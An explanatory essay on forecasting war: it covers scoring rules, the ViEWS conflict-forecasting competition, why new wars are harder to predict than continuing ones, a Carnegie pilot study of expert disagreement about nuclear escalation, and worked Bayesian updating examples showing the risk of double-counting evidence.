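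Suppose one analyst gives every crisis a 10 percent chance of war, and another gives every crisis 60 percent. If a crisis ends in war, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the second's lower score looks far better. But if nine other crises ended peacefully, the first analyst's average over all ten is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09 and the second's is (0.16 + 9 × 0.36)/10 = 0.34, so the first has a much better record. A single war cannot show whether a 10 percent forecast was good, because war should follow one in ten such forecasts even when they are good.

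The Brier score penalises someone who calls every war impossible, including one that happens, only slightly more than someone who gives the correct small probability. If one crisis in 100 ends in war, a person who says 0 percent every time has an average score of 0.0100 (lower is better), and a person who says 1 percent every time has 0.0099. The logarithmic score instead penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty for giving zero to something that happens is infinite. This makes it a good choice for discouraging false certainty about rare disasters.

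### New wars and continuing ones

Competitions can supply a much longer list of forecasts than a single crisis can. ViEWS, a conflict-forecasting project run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, held a competition to predict how deaths from fighting involving a government would change across Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of all the entries did better than the average individual entry. Entrants in a later competition had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, because a single best guess does not show the small chance of a catastrophe.

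Continuing wars are much easier to forecast than new ones. Where fighting is already under way, last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. Models that rely on a history of violence have little relevant data for countries that have been at peace for decades, and they miss many of the wars that start there.

A high overall score can hide this weakness. If ten of 100 countries are at war, and over the next year one of those wars ends and a new one begins elsewhere, a forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 98 countries but miss the only new war. Predictions for continuing and new wars therefore need separate scores. Claims that a war could not happen are nearly always about new wars, so a model's success with continuing wars is little reason to trust its forecasts of new ones.

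### Specialists and forecasters on nuclear war

Nuclear war is the hardest kind of war to forecast because forecasters have almost no past cases to learn from. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates, which Kwong and colleagues cite, ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

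Kwong and colleagues, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, ran a pilot study to see whether such disagreement was normal. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, experts on the countries, and forecasters with strong records. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. The participants privately estimated the chance that each crisis would climb from one level to the next:

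1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear attack on an American state

They discussed the reasons for escalation together but did not reveal their numbers, so that nobody would copy anyone else's.

Their estimates of the chance of nuclear war differed by many orders of magnitude. For one of the Chinese crises, the highest estimate of the chance of reaching the last level was about 10²⁰ times the lowest. Part of the reason is that multiplying the chances of the five steps also multiplies the disagreements about them. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets one in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times smaller.

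The study found no relationship between participants' field of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. In earlier studies, specialists had tended to be more pessimistic than forecasters about events in their own field. This study had only 36 participants, and their estimates varied widely, so a modest difference between the groups would have been hard to detect. The study also could not show which group was more accurate, because none of the crises happened.

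Most participants also stressed how uncertain the course of a crisis would be. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out nuclear war would follow the path they considered most likely out of sixteen. For every crisis, the participants were split among at least five favourite paths, so many of them must have been overconfident.

Kwong and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about escalation rather than from forecasting as a method. This is probably true of much of it, but they also report that some participants struggled with the conditional probabilities the exercise asked for (the chance of one step given that an earlier one has happened). Some of the most extreme answers may reflect only difficulty with the task. The pilot gives no usable figure for the risk of nuclear war, but its results are a strong reason to distrust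 anyone who offers a precise one.

### Updating a forecast

Someone who hears that a war would be too costly can calculate how much that should change a forecast. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance of war, or odds of 1 to 9. Commentators then say that the war would be too costly for anyone to start. Suppose that people say this before 90 percent of the crises that end in peace, and also before 60 percent of those that end in war. The odds become

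$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.60}{0.90} = \frac{2}{27}$$

which is a chance of about 7 percent. The argument is evidence for peace, but weak evidence, because people so often make it before wars as well.

Satellite pictures then show field hospitals near the border. Suppose that such hospitals appear before 50 percent of wars but in only 5 percent of crises that end peacefully. Seeing them makes the odds of war ten times higher, or 20 to 27, and raises the chance of war to about 43 percent. If the forecaster had looked for hospitals and found none, the chance would have fallen to about 4 percent.

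The calculation goes wrong if the forecaster counts the same evidence more than once. For example, three commentators who have read the same article on sanctions are making one argument, and two newspapers that publish pictures of the same hospitals are reporting one sign.

| Evidence counted | Odds of war | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| "Too costly" once | 2 to 27 | 7% |
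| "Too costly" once, hospitals once | 20 to 27 | 43% |
| "Too costly" three times, hospitals once | 80 to 243 | 25% |
| "Too costly" once, hospitals twice | 200 to 27 | 88% |

The forecaster at 43 percent has seen all the evidence that the last two have. Those two differ by 63 percentage points because each repeated a different piece of it.

Double-counting is harder to notice when the starting figure already reflects the evidence. If the 10 percent came from past crises in which people considered war ruinous, it already accounts for the argument from cost, and the forecaster should not lower it again. If a prediction market stands at 43 percent because traders have seen the hospitals, a forecaster who starts from that figure and multiplies the odds by ten again gets the same mistaken 88 percent.

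A sign can also become weaker evidence once governments know that others are watching for it. A government that is bluffing can set up field hospitals to look convincing. If field hospitals appeared before 25 percent of peaceful endings instead of 5 percent, they would only double the odds of war, and the forecast would rise from 7 percent to about 13 percent.
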